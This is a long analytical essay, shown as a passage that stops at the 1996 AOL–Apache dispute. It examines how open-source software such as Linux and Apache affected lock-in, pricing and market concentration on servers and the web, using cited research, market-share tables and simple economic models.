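# Open-source software's record against platform and cloud concentration, and what it suggests about open-weight AI

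## What lock-in is, and how open source is supposed to prevent it

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute its source code, the text programmers write to create a program. Academics and volunteers wrote much of the early code, and large companies now pay for much of the development. Linux, an operating system that the Finnish student Linus Torvalds began in 1991, runs most web servers and forms the core of Android, Google's operating system for phones. Other open-source projects include browsers, databases and programs that coordinate machines in data centres.

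Supporters of open source have long expected it not only to save licence fees but also to keep any one company from controlling software that everyone else needs. The European Commission, in its *EU Open Source Strategy*, offers "more control, less lock-in" as a remedy for Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. The record looks mixed. Open-source code is almost everywhere, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the cloud computing that runs on it. People now claim that open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can also prevent this kind of control. Judging that claim requires a clear idea of what lock-in is and how a licence could prevent it.

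### Lock-in and the terms around it

Lock-in is a customer's inability to leave a supplier without a high switching cost, meaning the money, time, retraining and risk involved in the move. Paul Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, finds that these costs arise wherever a buyer has made an investment that suits only the current seller and would have to be repeated for the next one. An office that has used Microsoft Word for ten years has made many such investments, mostly without noticing, by building up templates, habits and staff who know the menus.

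Denmark's digitalisation ministry got a look at them in 2025, when it gave 38 volunteers Collabora, an open-source office suite, in place of Word. According to TechSpot's *Denmark gives up on replacing Microsoft Office, for now* (2026), one tester was asking within an hour how to hide a pile of text styles that her Word templates had kept out of sight. The suite lacked the font those templates relied on. Random letters turned bold, and a few files from the finance ministry opened completely blank. An election cut the project short before anyone evaluated it, and nobody at the ministry uses the suite now. (The details come from internal emails, and people with complaints write more emails than people without, so this is weak evidence about how good Collabora is. It is decent evidence about what moving feels like.)

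The Swiss government has budgeted 9 million francs for a similar move of 3,000 workstations from Microsoft 365 to an open-source suite, TechSpot reported in *Switzerland is paying $11 million to stop using Outlook and Teams*. That comes to 3,000 francs a machine, though some of the money presumably pays for set-up work that wouldn't have to be repeated for later machines. An earlier trial with 172 employees went well for documents and email but less well for large video calls. The harder part is that many other applications depend on Microsoft's architecture, as ITPro notes in *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial*.

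The blank files from the finance ministry are a slightly different problem, because the tester could have rebuilt her own templates but had no say over what the ministry used. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product is worth more to each user as more people use it. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in their research survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, treat the two problems together because both tie a buyer to a seller when products are incompatible. Hale (2026) reported in *LibreOffice says Microsoft 'lock-in' with Office files is hurting users* that LibreOffice, the open-source project Collabora builds on, blames Microsoft's file formats for much of the trouble.

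Sellers who can lock customers in usually charge a low price first and a high one later, as when a printer is sold below cost and its ink above cost. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge, and nobody loses. Klemperer thinks this seldom happens, because firms with captive customers have less reason to compete for each other's customers. He also concedes that there is little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits. Hong and Rezende, who studied the choice between Linux and Windows on servers, found that switching costs mattered, but that researchers severely overestimate them if they ignore users' own preferences, since some customers stay because they like the product. Lock-in is also "seldom absolute", in Farrell and Klemperer's phrase, because a high enough price drives almost anyone out.

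Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Regulators often measure it with the index that the U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. If two companies split the market for phone operating systems 70 to 30, the index is 4,900 plus 900, or 5,800. A single monopolist scores 10,000, and American regulators generally treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market can be concentrated without much lock-in if customers could easily leave but choose to stay. A firm gets power over price from concentration and lock-in together.

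A layer is one level of the technology that a service needs. An online shop, for instance, needs the shop program, a database of stock and orders, an operating system, a computer in a data centre and the chips inside it, and a different company may supply each. Layers are usually complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are cheap. If laptops halve in price, for example, more people buy them, and each laptop needs an operating system.

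### What an open-source licence grants

Copyright normally forbids people to copy or alter a program. A licence permits some of what copyright forbids, and an open-source licence gives unusually broad permission. The standard definition, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), sets ten conditions. Among them, the source code must be available in the form a programmer would want to work with. Anyone may modify it and distribute the result. Anyone may sell the program as part of a larger collection without owing a royalty. The licence may not exclude any person, group or field of use, including business.

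Because of that last condition, an author who publishes code under such a licence cannot stop a competitor, or a much larger company, from making money with it.

Open-source licences come in two main families. Permissive licences, such as MIT and BSD, let a company use the code in a closed product and keep its own changes secret, usually on condition that it preserves the copyright notice. Copyleft licences forbid this. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* defines copyleft as a rule that anyone who redistributes a program, changed or unchanged, must pass on the same freedom to copy and change it. The programmer Richard Stallman founded the GNU Project in 1983 to build a free operating system. The project wrote the best-known copyleft licence, the General Public License (GPL), because it worried that middlemen would take free code, improve it a little and sell the result as a proprietary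 product.

However, the GPL's obligation applies only when software is redistributed. A company can run a modified program on its own servers and sell access over the internet without sharing its changes, because it has not redistributed the program. The Affero GPL, a stricter version for server software, closes this gap by requiring the company to release the modified source of any service it offers to the public, but it does not require the company to pay for the software.

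A fork is an independent version of an open project, started from a copy of its code. LibreOffice, for example, began when a group called The Document Foundation forked an older suite, OpenOffice (Watkins 2026, *Vendor lock-in or user freedom*). A licence may require changed versions to use a different name, so a fork often starts with identical software but no reputation.

### How openness is meant to limit a dominant firm

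The simplest way open source is supposed to prevent lock-in is by allowing rival suppliers. If anyone may copy and sell a program, no seller can charge much more than the cost of copying and supporting it, because another seller could undercut the price with the same product. Because the rival sells the same code, rather than the similar product an ordinary competitor would offer, a customer who switches has nothing to relearn.

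Openness also lets users leave without the owner's consent. Pollock (2016), in *Why Open Source Software Matters for Government and Civic Tech*, distinguishes lock-in to a technology from lock-in to a vendor. Users of any software become locked in to the technology because they build on it over the years. If it is proprietary, they are also locked in to its vendor. An open licence removes only the lock-in to the vendor. A government that has built its tax system on an open database would still find it difficult to change databases, but it can change the company that maintains the database, or hire its own engineers, and the original developer cannot stop it. This explains why open source did so little for the Danish testers. They were leaving a proprietary product, which was equally hard whatever licence the new one had. They would have benefited if they had later moved from Collabora's supplier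 to another.

Finally, the threat of a fork restrains whoever runs the project. In "Social and Political Infrastructure", a chapter of his handbook *Producing OSS*, Karl Fogel compares a project leader to a ruler who must govern carefully because her subjects can copy her entire territory at any time and move to the copy. Fogel argues that open projects therefore have no true dictators, even where everyone defers to one leader, and that forks are rare because leaders compromise to avoid them.

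Forks might be rare because the threat of forking works, or because forking is so hard that a project's leader can ignore the threat. Eric Raymond, who wrote several early essays on the culture of open-source programmers, described strong social pressure against forking in an essay reproduced on neonvagabond.xyz. He noted that the people who split projects such as the Emacs text editor felt they were going against a norm. A fork also needs programmers, so a threat to copy a program of ten million lines is much more credible from a large company that could maintain the copy than from people who could not.

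Rival supply has its own weakness, at least early on. Klemperer writes that strong network effects tend to favour a proprietary technology over an open one such as Linux, because the proprietary technology has a single owner with a reason to spend money on winning the market. An open program has no owner who would collect its later profits in the same way, so nobody has quite the same reason to subsidise its first users.

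### Why the profit can move next door

Even if all three mechanisms work and the software becomes free, the customer still needs the other layers. *Strategy Letter V* (2002), a blog post by the programmer Joel Spolsky, explains that when a product's complements get cheaper, demand for the product rises and its seller can charge more. Spolsky concludes that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." To commoditise a product is to get many sellers to offer interchangeable versions of it, so that its price falls towards cost.

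Spolsky used this to explain why large companies paid for open source. IBM was turning into a consulting business, and consulting is a complement of business software, so IBM wanted the software cheap. Sun and HP sold computers, and paid programmers to improve a free desktop for them. These companies were helping to remove profit from a layer where somebody else earned it, without giving up profit in general. Spolsky also noted that office software was not yet a commodity, because leaving Microsoft Office involved switching costs even when the rival suite was free.

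Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor known for the theory of disruptive innovation, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He explained it at an open-source business conference in March 2004, in a talk whose transcript Asymco republished as *Ten years ago* (2014). While a product is not yet good enough for its customers, the company that designs all of it as one integrated system makes the best version and earns most of the profit. By Christensen's figures, IBM in its early years had 70% of the computer market and 95% of its profit. Once the product is better than most people need, customers stop paying extra for improvements. Makers then assemble it from standard parts, as any competitor can, and the profit moves to whichever part still limits performance. When IBM entered personal computers, it kept the assembly but bought the processor from Intel and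 the operating system from Microsoft, and the profit went to those two companies.

Christensen thought open source would do this to the operating system and the database. Standard, adaptable software at one layer lets the company at the next layer tune its own product and charge a premium for it. "Google runs on Linux, and the operating system disappears into the search engine," he told the conference. He called the principle the "law of conservation of modularity" there, but its original name was the "law of conservation of attractive profits", according to the business publication Every.

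Christensen's theory is much less exact than a law. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books who was in the audience, agreed about Google but disputed Christensen's account of where Red Hat, a company that sells Linux to businesses, earned its money. Christensen also forecast that mobile phones would become standard assemblies and that the profit would move away from the handset. Three years later Apple introduced the iPhone, a closed and tightly integrated handset, and earned large profits from it. A defender can answer that the iPhone changed what counted as good enough, but then the theory mostly identifies the profitable layer after the fact. The profit may also disappear. Spolsky's example was Sun, which promoted both free software and Java, a language whose programs ran on any maker's machine. Sun was driving down the price of both things it could have charged for, software and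 hardware, and in a case like that the gain goes to customers.

Whether it does depends on how many firms compete in the neighbouring layer. Suppose a customer values an online service at $100. The software vendor charges $40 for the program, and the host, the company whose computers run it, charges another $40 and has costs of $20. The customer pays $80 and is $20 better off. Now suppose the software becomes free.

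| | Paid software | Free software, many hosts | Free software, one host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Customer's gain | $20 | $80 | $0 |
| Vendor's revenue | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Host's profit | $20 | $0 | $80 |

If the software is free and many hosts offer it, they undercut each other until the price reaches cost, and the customer keeps the whole saving. If there is only one host, nobody can undercut it. The customer would pay up to $100 for the whole service, so the host can raise its price by every dollar the vendor stops charging. Spolsky saw the same possibility in web browsers, where a company with a monopoly in free browsers could still make money by raising the price of Windows.

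Most real markets fall between the two columns, and two changes to the example show what pushes a market toward one or the other. If there are many hosts but switching costs the customer $30, the present host can charge up to $50 before a rival's $20 becomes the better deal, so lock-in at the hosting layer restores some of the pricing power that competition took away. If there is only one host but the customer could run the free program on its own machines for $70, the host can no longer charge $100, because the customer would leave at any price above $70. With the paid software, running it independently would have cost $110, more than the service was worth. This fallback is what the open licence contributes in a concentrated market, and its value depends on how cheaply an ordinary customer can use it.

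### Five questions for each case

The arguments for and against open source lead to different predictions, and five questions are enough to tell which argument fits a given project.

1. Did the open version win users? A program that few people run puts no pressure on anyone's price.
2. What happened to price? The customer's whole bill matters here, since in the example the software costs nothing whether the bill is $20 or $100.
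3. Could customers leave, and at what cost? They might go to another supplier of the same software, or run it themselves.
4. Who steered the project? A single company may have done so, or a foundation with many members, and it matters whether anyone else had the programmers to sustain a fork.
5. Where did profit and control settle? If they left the software layer, the thing to find out is which layer they went to, and how many firms compete there.

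## Linux against Unix and Windows on servers

A server is a computer that stores data or runs programs for many other machines over a network. In the mid-1990s, a bank that needed a powerful one usually bought it from Sun Microsystems, IBM or Hewlett-Packard (HP), and the operating system came with it. Sun's Solaris, IBM's AIX and HP's HP-UX were all versions of Unix, which engineers at AT&T's Bell Labs began developing in 1969 and AT&T licensed widely.

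### Unix and the hardware it came with

Each version of Unix ran mainly on its maker's own processors. A program built for Solaris on a Sun chip would not start on an IBM machine, and the versions differed enough that moving a program often meant rewriting parts of it. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, the essayist peteridah, who trained as a Sun administrator, remembers each purchase as a complete relationship with the vendor, involving specialised hardware, certified engineers, vendor support and long procurement cycles. Sun could charge a good deal for its computers because a customer who wanted a cheaper one also had to replace the operating system, adapt the programs and retrain the staff.

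Windows NT, which Microsoft released in 1993, removed part of this lock-in. It ran on standard machines with Intel processors from Compaq, Dell and many others, so buyers could choose among hardware makers but still depended on Microsoft for the operating system.

### How Linux separated the system from the machine

Torvalds wrote Linux for an ordinary Intel PC. It imitated Unix closely, which mattered more for its later success than anything new in it. Programmers could usually move a Unix program to Linux by recompiling it (translating its source code again for a different processor) and fixing whatever broke. Unix administrators already knew the commands. A company moving from Solaris to Linux therefore kept much of its investment in Solaris, which it would have lost by moving to Windows NT.

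Intel processors were improving quickly because sales of personal computers paid for their development. By the late 1990s they were good enough for work such as serving web pages, which divides easily among many computers. A firm could replace one large Sun machine with a rack of cheap Intel machines, and if one failed, the others would keep running.

Finally, nobody owned the combination. Red Hat and the German company SUSE sold Linux with support, and any computer maker could install it. A customer who disliked Dell's price could run the same software on an HP machine, and one who disliked Red Hat's service could hire somebody else to maintain nearly identical code. (Nearly, because business programs often came with a guarantee for only one or two suppliers' versions of Linux, so changing supplier still took some work.)

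Linux was still not ready for a bank, because its hardware support was patchy and it handled machines with many processors badly. IBM helped to change that. In December 2000 its chief executive, Lou Gerstner, said the company would spend about $1 billion on Linux the following year, and by early 2002 IBM said it had already earned most of the money back in sales. IBM had reasons to back Linux besides the consulting business that Spolsky pointed to. It sold several families of servers that could not run each other's programs, and Linux could run on all of them. Linux also weakened Sun and Microsoft, which earned much of their money from operating systems they controlled.

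### Shares and revenue since 1998

Linux's early share of the server market is hard to measure because the program is free, and the available figures differ widely. The market-research firm IDC estimated that Linux made up about a quarter of the server operating systems sold in 1999, against 38% for Windows NT. Data from Gartner, another research firm, suggest a much smaller share two years later. Two Harvard economists used Gartner's 2001 shipments for 45 countries in a study described below, and their equation implies about seven Linux shipments for every hundred of Microsoft's in a country where half of all software was pirated and income per person was $10,000. The two firms were probably counting different things. Sales and shipments can also understate Linux's use, because one purchased copy could legally be installed on a hundred machines and a server sold with Windows might later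 be switched to Linux.

Hardware revenue is easier to count, but it understates Linux because Linux machines were cheap. By IDC's figures, Windows servers brought in more revenue than Unix servers for the first time in 2005, $17.7 billion against $17.5 billion, while Linux servers brought in about $5.3 billion. So for the first decade, much of the business that Unix lost went to Windows. Linux's share of server revenue passed a quarter by the end of 2013. Standard Intel machines would have hurt Unix vendors even without Linux, but the customers who left would then have had only one operating system supplier to go to.

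In mid-1998, Linux ran one machine on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Since November 2017, it has run all 500.

*2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* (Corbet and Kroah-Hartman, 2017) put Linux at 90% of the work on public clouds, where customers rent computing from companies such as Amazon. Its publisher, the Linux Foundation, exists to support Linux, so the number may be generous. Microsoft said in 2018 that Linux ran on about half the virtual machines in its own cloud, a figure that is harder to dismiss because Microsoft sells the competing Windows. Companies' own systems look more mixed. Open source reached 55% in the operating-system category of a 2025 Linux Foundation survey, according to P3 Institute's *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy*, whose author was a partner in one of Red Hat's early investors.

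Sun's revenue peaked at about $18 billion in the year to June 2001 and fell to $12.5 billion the year after. In 2009 Oracle, the database company, agreed to buy Sun for $7.4 billion, down from a peak market value of around $200 billion. The sudden part of the fall came when the dot-com companies that had bought Sun's machines went bankrupt, but Linux better explains why the revenue never came back. According to peteridah, when customers started buying servers again, cheap Intel machines running Linux, which professionals had once called toys, were taking real work from Sun. Sun eventually sold Linux too, and in 2005 it published most of Solaris, its version of Unix, as open source, but by then few customers needed another free Unix.

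### Microsoft's change of mind

Microsoft's managers saw the threat from open source early. In October 1998 someone leaked an internal memo by Vinod Valloppillil, a Microsoft engineer, to Eric Raymond, who published it with sarcastic notes. It and later leaks became known as the Halloween documents. Valloppillil judged that open source directly threatened Microsoft's revenue, above all on servers, and that its quality could match that of commercial software. He also warned that spreading fear and doubt, a common tactic against small competitors, would not work on Linux because customers did not have to worry about a company behind it going bankrupt.

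His most interesting suggestion concerned protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data. A Linux server could replace a Windows server without anyone's desktop noticing, provided both followed the same public rules for web pages, email and files. Valloppillil proposed that Microsoft extend those rules with features of its own, so that Windows desktops would work best with Windows servers. In other words, he wanted to recreate in the network the switching cost that Sun had enjoyed in its hardware. (Microsoft confirmed that the memo was genuine but said it was one engineer's analysis and did not represent company policy.)

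In 2001 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, called Linux a cancer because, he said, its copyleft licence attached itself to everything it touched. Eleven years later Microsoft began offering Linux machines on Azure, its cloud service, and in 2014 his successor, Satya Nadella, showed a slide that read "Microsoft loves Linux". Microsoft charges for Azure machines by the hour, whichever operating system they run. peteridah describes the change as Microsoft moving its tollbooth from Windows to Azure. That seems right, and it means Microsoft could accept free software without accepting a smaller business.

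### Why a free rival need not win

Many supporters of Linux expected Windows to disappear from servers. It seems that a product that costs nothing and improves faster than its paid competitor should eventually take the whole market. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006), in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, built a mathematical model to test that expectation. A duopoly is a market with two sellers, and this one is mixed because only one of them, Microsoft, seeks a profit.

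In the model, new customers arrive in each period, and each one either buys Windows or gets Linux for free. Each system improves as it gains users, because they report faults and attract programmers who write applications. The effect of past users fades over time. Windows starts out ahead, but one Linux user improves Linux as much as *s* Windows users improve Windows, where *s* is greater than 1.

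Let *b* be the amount the keenest customer would pay to have Windows rather than Linux. Other customers would pay less, spread evenly down to zero. If Microsoft charges a price *p*, it sells to everyone who values the difference at more than *p*, and its share of the new customers is

*q* = 1 − *p*/*b*.

The value of *b* rises as Windows's lead in users grows, with each Linux user weighted by *s*. If *b* falls to zero, nobody will pay for Windows.

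Suppose *s* = 3 and the two systems are equally good when Windows has exactly three times as many users as Linux. If Microsoft cared only about today's profit, it would charge half of *b* and sell to 50 of every hundred newcomers. The 50 who chose Linux would count as 150, so Windows's lead would shrink each period until both the lead and Windows disappeared. If Microsoft is patient, it charges a fifth of *b* and sells to 80 of every hundred. The 20 who choose Linux count as 60, so Windows keeps its lead. Microsoft then earns 0.16*b* per newcomer instead of 0.25*b*, but it can keep earning that amount.

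Any share above 75% would do in this example, and in general Microsoft needs more than *s*/(1 + *s*) of each new group. The faster Linux learns, the lower Microsoft's price must be. If *s* is 9, Microsoft must win more than 90% of newcomers and charge less than a tenth of *b*. But it never has to leave the market, however large *s* becomes, because it can always cut its price until enough people buy. Linux can't do the same, because its price is already zero and nobody sets it with the future in mind. The authors conclude that open-source programmers' speed in fixing faults can't make up for this strategic disadvantage.

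Customers pay less for Windows than they would without Linux, even if they never use Linux. In the model, a free competitor can hold down a dominant firm's price for decades while its own share stays small, provided that enough customers regard it as a real alternative.

The result depends on several assumptions, and Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat examine what happens without them. If the advantage of past users fades very quickly, Microsoft may be unable to keep a lead even by giving Windows away, provided Linux is the better system when their user bases are equal. Heavy fixed costs also make Microsoft more likely to give up, since it has to pay programmers out of reduced revenue. Customers who look ahead can help either side, because they choose the system they expect to be better later. This gives each side a reason to influence their expectations, and legal threats are one way to do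 so. In 2003 SCO, a company that claimed rights to a version of Unix, sued IBM for $1 billion and threatened Linux users with lawsuits.

Customers who insist on Linux at any price matter most for the history of servers. With *s* = 3, if more than a quarter of newcomers refuse Windows, Microsoft can't reach the 75% it needs and eventually has to leave the market. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat looked for this effect in 22 countries, ten of which had government bodies that promoted open source. After allowing for income and piracy, those ten had about three more Linux shipments per hundred Microsoft shipments than the others. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and governments may have promoted what their engineers already liked.

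A 2003 draft of *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* said that competition on servers had motivated the model, so its predictions can fairly be compared with what happened there. Windows did stay in the market, as predicted. But the model also implied that Windows, once ahead, would stay ahead, and in the public cloud it clearly did not. One reason is that the model leaves out Unix, which had much of the installed base on servers in the 1990s. Linux could take over Unix's programs and administrators. The other reason is probably that committed customers such as Google ran huge numbers of identical machines and wanted to change the operating system's code themselves, which Microsoft would not let them do at any price.

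### Why desktops went the other way

On personal computers, the model's prediction has held for a quarter of a century. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained why in 1999, in its *Findings of Fact* in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The court found that Windows had at least 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. Linux had between ten and fifteen million users, but most of them ran it on servers.

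The judge called this obstacle the "applications barrier to entry." People buy an operating system for the programs that run on it, and programmers write for the system most people have, so a new system with few users attracts few programs and therefore few new users. Windows supported over 70,000 applications. Apple's Mac OS had more than 12,000, too few for most Windows users to consider it. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars attracting programs to OS/2 Warp, its competitor to Windows, but gave up in 1996 after reaching about 2,500 programs and a tenth of the market.

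Volunteers don't need a large market to justify writing a program, but the District Court rejected the idea that open source could therefore escape this circle. It reasoned that only so many programmers would work without pay, and that they might produce a good browser or an office suite but not the whole range of programs ordinary users expected. Being free didn't help Linux much either, because Windows was a very small part of the cost of a PC. Replacing it saved little, and even a large increase in its price would barely have changed the total.

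Servers avoided the barrier because the owner of a web server might care about only one important program, not 70,000 others. Technicians chose the operating system, and visitors to a website couldn't tell which one had sent the page, so a company could replace its servers one at a time without visitors having to learn anything. Desktop users, by contrast, deal with the operating system every few minutes and bring along years of files, as the Danish ministry's testers did in 2025.

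StatCounter, which estimates shares from visits to websites, put Linux at about 4% of desktop computers worldwide in 2024 and 2025. The judge had mentioned a way round the barrier. Programs might move onto servers and reach users through a browser, which would make the operating system matter less. He thought, correctly, that this was years away. Much of this shift has since happened, but it made it easier to use a Mac or a phone as well as a Linux PC, and Apple and Google had far more to spend on attracting users.

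### Who pays for the kernel and who gained from it

Paid developers now write most of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and shares it among programs. In 1999 the court described Linux as the work of a global network of developers who contributed their labour for free, which may have been accurate then. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes to the version of the kernel that Torvalds released in February 2026, and traced them to 2,141 developers and at least 227 employers. People known to be working for no employer wrote 3.9% of the changes, and Corbet could not identify an employer for another 9.8%, so volunteers wrote at most about one change in seven.

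| Employer | Share of changes, version 6.19 | Share of maintainers' approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Microsoft | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |

The right-hand column comes closer to measuring control. Maintainers are the experienced developers who look after parts of the kernel and decide which changes to pass upwards, with Torvalds making the final decision. Meta writes few changes but employs people who approve a great many. Maintainer jobs go to developers who stay with the project, but Corbet found that of the 5,424 developers who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022, 36% contributed to only one release and fewer than one in five were still active in 2025.

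Even so, no firm is close to running the project. The employers' shares of changes give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 350, far below what regulators call highly concentrated. IBM and Red Hat, which IBM bought for $34 billion in 2019, together account for about 7.4% of the changes, slightly less than Google. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit with over a thousand member organisations, pays Torvalds's salary. P3 Institute likens such foundations to referees, whose neutrality matters most when competing companies share a project.

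Companies contribute mainly because keeping changes to themselves takes more work. A company has to refit a private improvement to each new version, every nine or ten weeks, whereas all the kernel's developers share the work of maintaining one that Torvalds accepts. Any of the larger firms could fork the kernel, but it would then have to match the work of all the others or fall behind. The work needed to keep up has been growing. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them newcomers, in the October 2026 release.

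Selling Linux was a decent business, as Red Hat's price suggests, but the companies that gained most were those that ran it on enormous numbers of machines. If a commercial licence cost $500, an invented but plausible figure, a firm with a million servers would save half a billion dollars each time it replaced them. peteridah names Google, Amazon, Facebook and Netflix as beneficiaries, along with millions of small businesses that could try out an idea before they could have afforded a commercial contract. The small businesses did save money, but so did all their competitors, while the largest firms could combine the saving with data centres that few others could afford to build.

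Linux's licence requires very little of cloud providers in return, since running Linux for paying customers doesn't count as redistributing it. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, is not among the twenty most active employers in Corbet's figures, whether ranked by changes, lines of code or approvals.

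## The Apache web server against Netscape and Microsoft

Many of the cheap Linux machines that replaced Unix computers in the late 1990s ran a web server, a program that sends pages to browsers on request. The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) sets the rules for these requests and replies. Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first web server in 1990 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. He published the HTTP rules, so anyone could write another server.

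By 1995 Netscape, which made the most popular browser, was also selling a $1,495 web server and a $5,000 one that could take payments securely, according to *1995*, MacManus's history of the web in that year. Microsoft announced its own server, Internet Information Server (IIS), in May 1995 and included it with Windows NT. O'Reilly, the publisher, recalls that both companies wanted to control the browser and the server because that would give them the kind of hold on the internet that Microsoft had on the PC.

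### What a firm could do with both ends

Suppose one company's browser is on most desktops, and the company adds a feature that works only with its own server. Websites buy that server to offer the feature. People with other browsers find that some pages work badly, and a few of them switch. The company now has more browser and server users, so its next private feature spreads more easily. After several rounds, the web's standards are in practice whatever those two programs do, and a rival has to imitate them without a written description.

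None of this has to be deliberate. Behlendorf (1999), in *Open Source as a Business Strategy*, pointed out that a vendor could misread the protocol and make the same mistake in its browser and its server. The pair would work perfectly together. Only customers who mixed vendors would have trouble, and each vendor would tell them to buy the matching product. Brian Behlendorf thought this could end in two or more separate webs. (He had helped to start Apache, so he was hardly neutral.)

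### From patches to the most popular server

In early 1995 most websites ran a free server from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. Its author, Rob McCool, had left in mid-1994 and later joined Netscape. Development had stalled, and webmasters were repairing the program themselves. Behlendorf, who ran the website of *Wired* magazine, had written a patch, a small change to the code, because the NCSA server couldn't check passwords for as many readers as *Wired* had.

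That February a group of eight began pooling their patches to NCSA's server, which NCSA had stopped maintaining. They tested the result on their own sites and released it in April as Apache, according to the Apache HTTP Server Project's *About Apache*. NCSA soon resumed development, and two of its developers joined Apache's mailing list to swap fixes, but users had begun switching to Apache. In April 1996 the Apache Group (1996) announced that its server had reached 29% of websites, against 26% for NCSA's.

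The patched code needed an overhaul, and in the summer of 1995 Robert Thau redesigned it around modules. A small core handled connections and basic requests, and everything else, such as logging or password checks, plugged into it through a published interface. Anyone who wanted a new feature could write a module without asking the Apache Group or waiting for its next release. Behlendorf says the design also let the group hand large jobs to other teams, including a module that put the Perl programming language inside the server.

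Apache therefore stayed small. Valloppillil's leaked Microsoft memo, *Open Source Software & Linux* (1998), gives its size as 80,000 lines of code, against 500,000 for the Linux kernel. A few competent people could maintain a program of that size, so even a modest company could credibly threaten to fork it. Valloppillil mentioned a customer that ran an online shop on Apache partly because one or two of its own developers could take over the code.

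The members ran the project by voting on its mailing list. During a release cycle, a change to the code needed three votes in favour, and one veto with a convincing technical reason could stop it. Because the licence was permissive, IBM could build a commercial product on Apache in 1998.

### Why a website became cheap

Apache alone could send out fixed pages, but a shop or a forum needs pages that change. To build these, programmers usually added MySQL, a free database, and PHP, a free language for writing web pages. When a visitor to a bookshop's site asked for new titles, Apache passed the request to a PHP program, which looked up the titles in MySQL and built a page for Apache to send back. The combination of these programs with Linux got the name LAMP in late 1998. All of it could run on one ordinary PC, while a shop that bought Netscape's $5,000 server still had to find a database.

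Hosting companies made running a site on Apache cheaper still, because one copy can serve thousands of sites. Netcraft's *July 2000 Web Server Survey* (2000) reported that FreeServe, a British internet provider, hosted about 150,000 customer sites on four internet addresses. It also found that Hotmail, the email service Microsoft had bought in 1997, was still answering at least 90% of requests with Apache on FreeBSD, a free version of Unix. Microsoft was only beginning to move Hotmail to Windows.

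### Three ways of counting websites

Netcraft, a British internet research company, has surveyed the web every month since August 1995, checking which server software runs on each site it can find. The market shares it reports differ greatly depending on what it counts.

*All sites* counts every web address that responds, including thousands of identical placeholder pages put up by domain-name sellers. *Active sites* leaves out most of those placeholders. Netcraft compares the front pages at each IP address and counts only those whose structure differs, using a sample when an address hosts more than a hundred sites. *Busiest sites* covers the million sites that users of Netcraft's browser extension visit most often, and those users may not be typical of web users in general.

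Netscape's share of all sites peaked at 17% in March 1996, according to Netcraft's *Why do you need so many sites?*. The table uses later Netcraft figures from Clark (1998), in *Apache*, the July 2000 survey, the *November 2005 Web Server Survey* and the *July 2017 Web Server Survey*. The Netscape figure for 2005 includes the products of Sun, which took over Netscape's servers.

| Date | What Netcraft counted | Apache | Microsoft | Netscape |
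|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | All sites | 47.9% | 21.8% | 9.6% |
| June 2000 | All sites | 62.5% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| June 2000 | Active sites | 59.6% | 26.8% | 2.6% |
| November 2005 | Active sites | 69.4% | 24.3% | 0.6% |
| July 2017 | All sites | 17.8% | 53.2% | not listed |
| July 2017 | Active sites | 45.2% | 7.5% | not listed |

Microsoft's apparent lead in 2017 came from huge numbers of automatically generated sites on relatively few computers. The count of active sites better shows what people who build websites choose.

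IIS still ran about a quarter of active sites ten years after Microsoft announced it. O'Reilly is therefore wrong that Apache had made it "history" within a few years, though he is right about Netscape's server. MacManus thinks the release of IIS hurt Netscape even more than the release of Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, because Netscape made most of its money from servers. IIS had passed Netscape's servers by April 1997. If MacManus is right, the $5,000 web server did not disappear solely because of open source, since Microsoft was giving away a closed-source server at the same time.

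### Putting a price on a free program

National accounts record software at the price people pay for it, so a free program adds almost nothing to them, however many businesses depend on it. In *Digital dark matter and the economic contribution of Apache*, economists Shane Greenstein and Frank Nagle (2014) call such unpriced goods digital dark matter. They used a 1% sample of the web servers in the United States that faced the public internet to estimate how many copies of Apache were running, and valued the copies at the price of comparable commercial software. The total was between $2 billion and $12 billion, or 1.3% to 8.7% of the value of all the packaged software that American businesses held as investment.

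The range is wide because nobody knows what each Apache user would otherwise have bought. Even the lower figure may be too high for users who would have gone without a website if they had to pay. But the sample leaves out servers inside company networks, and the method counts only savings on software, not the businesses that started because websites had become cheap. *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, a follow-up by Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, found that upgrades to free server software also distort economists' explanations of why some firms are more productive than others.

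### Whether Apache or HTTP kept the web open

Behlendorf and his colleagues believed that Apache had kept any one company from owning the web's protocols. Their best evidence is a dispute with AOL, then a very large American internet provider. On 15 December 1996, AOL's proxies, which fetched pages for its subscribers, began rejecting replies from a test version of Apache because the replies were labelled HTTP/1.1, the newest version of the protocol. AOL told subscribers that the website was at fault.

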